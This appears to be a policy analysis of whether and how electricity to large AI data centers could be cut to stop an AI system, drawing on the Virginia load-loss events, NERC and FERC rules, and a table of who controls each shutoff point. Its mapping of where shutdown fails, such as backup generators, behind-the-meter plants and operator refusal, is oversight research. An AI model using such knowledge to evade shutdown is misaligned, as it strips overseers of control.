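Microsoft's large Fairwater site in Atlanta has little backup power. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company chose the location for its reliable grid power and left out on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power paths for its AI processors. It expects the site to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the computing equipment there can draw 321 megawatts.

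If the utility disconnected Fairwater Atlanta, the AI processors should stop almost immediately, whether or not Microsoft's staff cooperated. Microsoft's description covers only the processors, so storage and networking equipment may have backup power.

TechRadar's *Why AI is re-designing data center architecture* reports that other companies are designing training facilities without backup generators. Uptime Institute cites Verrus, a Google spin-off whose designs rely on software and batteries instead. At an industry roundtable reported by Uptime Institute (2025), participants expected cost and performance to rule out spare capacity for individual training machines.

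Interruptions do less harm in training than in serving users, so data centers that serve users have more reason to pay for generators. If companies buy generators on this basis, a grid cut would be more likely to stop an AI system that is still in training than one already in use.

### The Virginia event of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. The failure caused a short circuit, and the line's protection correctly disconnected the line within a twentieth of a second.

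Many short circuits clear by themselves, so utilities set their equipment to try switching a line back on. Here the equipment at each end of the line tried three times. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused more short circuits, and NERC counted six in 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

A UPS can easily cover a gap that short. But many of the data centers also had controls that counted voltage dips. Typically, these controls move a data center to backup power after three dips within a minute, and it stays there until someone switches it back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours. The total reduction was about 1,500 megawatts, all of it from data centers.

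No utility equipment disconnected any of the data centers. The grid suddenly had too much generation, so its frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Local voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators switched off voltage-support equipment. NERC found no significant problems when the data centers came back, but warned that large loads returning too quickly could cause trouble in future.

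The computing presumably continued throughout, since data centers switch to backup power to prevent an outage. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop an AI system from the utility's control room, because these data centers lost grid power without warning and were built to cope with it.

The same area lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand again in February 2025 and about 3,800 on 22 July 2026, the largest such event in PJM's history. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service, and data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to drop off the grid. PJM cut generation and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC's standards allow.

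A deliberate disconnection of one 500-megawatt data center would be about an eighth the size of the 2026 event, and operators could prepare for it. Disconnecting a multi-gigawatt campus all at once might raise the voltage enough to make neighbouring data centers switch to backup power too, so a utility would probably want to reduce the campus's load in steps.

### What NERC has asked for since

So far NERC has relied mostly on recommendations and has required very little. According to NERC (2026), utilities' planning studies had not predicted the load losses, so NERC sent the utilities a set of recommendations in September 2025. Their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures for data centers.

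In May 2026 NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), which lists seven actions and also covers data centers co-located with power plants. Utilities and grid operators had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August, but NERC will not penalise them for failing to carry out the actions.

Several of the actions would help someone who needed to disconnect a data center:

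- Grid operators should set up direct communication with data centers and issue instructions to them in order to prevent emergencies.
- Planners should find out when each data center expects to switch to its own generators, and whether it is used for AI training, serving users, cryptocurrency or ordinary computing.
- Transmission owners should test circuit breakers and protection equipment with the customer before supplying power.

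NERC is drafting binding standards for data centers. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered it to file the first of them by the end of the year, and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026) summarised the August drafts for ERCOT. The drafts would require data center owners to comply with operating instructions from grid operators. Data center operators would also need a working channel for person-to-person communication, and training in how to follow spoken instructions.

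The drafts apply to data centers of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. They cover sites that get their power through equipment connected to the bulk power system, which appears to include behind-the-meter sites synchronised with the grid. They would not cover a site permanently isolated from the grid.

Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards had passed NERC's final ballot by mid-October. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). If FERC approves them, grid operators could give orders directly to the people running a data center, which PJM could not do at Susquehanna. But NERC writes its standards to protect the grid, so an order to stop a dangerous program while the grid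 is healthy would still need another legal basis.

NERC's first standards don't address data centers disconnecting themselves from the grid during brief disturbances. Its rules on that are due in 2027. PJM (2026) has proposed its own rules, which would take effect on 16 January 2027 and give existing data centers a year to comply. PJM's proposal and the ride-through rules Texas approved in July both concern brief disturbances. They would not stop a data center from starting its generators after a utility had disconnected it.

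### Who can cut the power at each point

The table lists the places where whoever controls the equipment could lawfully cut the power. It combines the two kinds of synchronised site behind the meter, because they differ only in whether the grid takes over when the plant stops. "Backup" means the data center's own batteries and generators. Without backup, computing stops almost at once when the power is cut. Batteries alone keep it running for minutes, and generators can keep it running for hours or longer.

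| Where the cut happens | Front of the meter, beside a plant | Behind the meter, synchronised | Islanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the data center's operator | Data center staff act. Computing stops when they shut it down. Nobody else loses power. | Data center staff act. Computing stops when they shut it down. Nobody else loses power. |
| The data center's feeder | The utility holds the switch. Computing stops when backup runs out. Nobody else loses power if the feeder serves only this site. | The plant's owner or the data center holds the switch. Computing stops when backup runs out. Nobody else loses power. | The plant's owner or the data center holds the switch. Computing stops when backup runs out. Nobody else loses power. |
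| The generator | The plant's owner holds the switch. Computing continues on grid power. The grid loses the plant's output. | The plant's owner holds the switch. Computing continues if the site may draw enough grid power, and otherwise stops when backup runs out. The grid loses any surplus. | The plant's owner holds the switch. Computing stops when backup runs out. Nobody else loses power. |
| The gas supply, at gas plants | The plant's owner or the pipeline company holds the valve. Computing continues on grid power. The grid loses the plant's output. | The plant's owner or the pipeline company holds the valve. The effect on computing and the grid is the same as stopping the generator. Other gas users may lose supply if the pipe is shared. | The plant's owner or the pipeline company holds the valve. Computing stops when backup runs out. Other gas users may lose supply if the pipe is shared.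 |
| The plant's point of interconnection | The transmission owner holds the switch. Computing continues, because the data center has its own grid connection. The grid loses the plant's output. | The transmission owner holds the switch. Computing may continue on the plant's power. If the plant trips, computing stops when backup runs out. The grid loses any surplus. | There is no connection to open. |

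Ordering the operator to shut down is the only option that can also shut off the backup power, because the data center's staff control the batteries and generators. It also puts the least strain on the equipment, since the staff can save their work and shut the machines down in order. Texas regulators have already required one data center to be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, although that order does not stop it from computing on backup power. However, the staff or their company may refuse an order to shut down.

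If they do refuse, the feeder is the best place to cut, because cutting it affects only one customer and not the power plant. A large data center may have several feeders, and someone would have to open all of them. When the data center is in front of the meter, the utility can do this from its own control room.

Stopping the generator at an islanded site cuts off the electricity, as long as all the spare generators stop too. At a synchronised site with grid backup, the data center would draw power from the grid instead. To cut off both sources without disconnecting the feeder, the plant's owner would have to stop the plant and the transmission owner would have to open the grid connection. The two companies would need to coordinate, and the region would lose whatever electricity the plant was exporting.

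The grid operator's influence is most obvious at the point of interconnection, but the effect of a cut there is the hardest to predict because it depends on whether the plant can keep running without the grid.

### Whether co-location leaves control in fewer hands

The feeder row of the table supports concerns about co-location. When a data center is in front of the meter, an outside company, the utility, holds a switch that cuts off that data center and nobody else. The utility's staff have practised disconnecting customers, are used to taking orders from a grid operator, and have no stake in what the computers are doing. Behind the meter, that switch passes to a company that earns money from keeping the data center on. If the AI developer also owns the plant, the pipeline company may be the only outsider with a direct way to cut the power.

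The opposing argument is that a single plant with a single gas pipeline is simpler to shut down than a grid supply. Power on a grid comes from many generators over interconnected lines, so stopping any one generator makes little difference to a data center. An islanded plant supplies only the data center, so stopping it cuts off nobody else.

This is true of generation but less so of delivery. A utility can disconnect a data center without shutting down the grid by opening the breakers at the substation that serves it. A single plant may also have many generators, as Meta's El Paso site will, with 813.

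The argument about gas is stronger. At many islanded sites, an outside pipeline company can shut off the gas, much as a utility can cut power to a grid-connected site. If the site's backup generators also burn gas from that pipeline, a shutoff would leave only the batteries. Gas supply has already given one public official influence over an off-grid project. Axios reported that the New Mexico land official's rejection of Project Jupiter's pipeline could contribute to a delay of years.

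That official was deciding about a pipeline that did not exist yet. Once gas is flowing, the pipeline company has a contract to deliver it and would need a lawful reason to stop. Grid operators have a chain of command and a five-minute deadline for shedding load, but there appears to be no comparable procedure for asking a pipeline company to cut off a data center because of what its computers are doing.

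Ownership also matters more than the number of plants or pipes. If a separate company owns the generators, as Williams does at Meta's Ohio campus, officials could approach that company even if the AI developer refused to help. The generator owner would risk losing its customer, but it would not be shutting down its own computers. Officials would have to persuade or compel the developer itself where it owns everything.

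The concern that fewer parties would control the power therefore seems justified for the main supply, especially at sites where the AI developer owns the plant. It applies less to backup power, which was already under private control.
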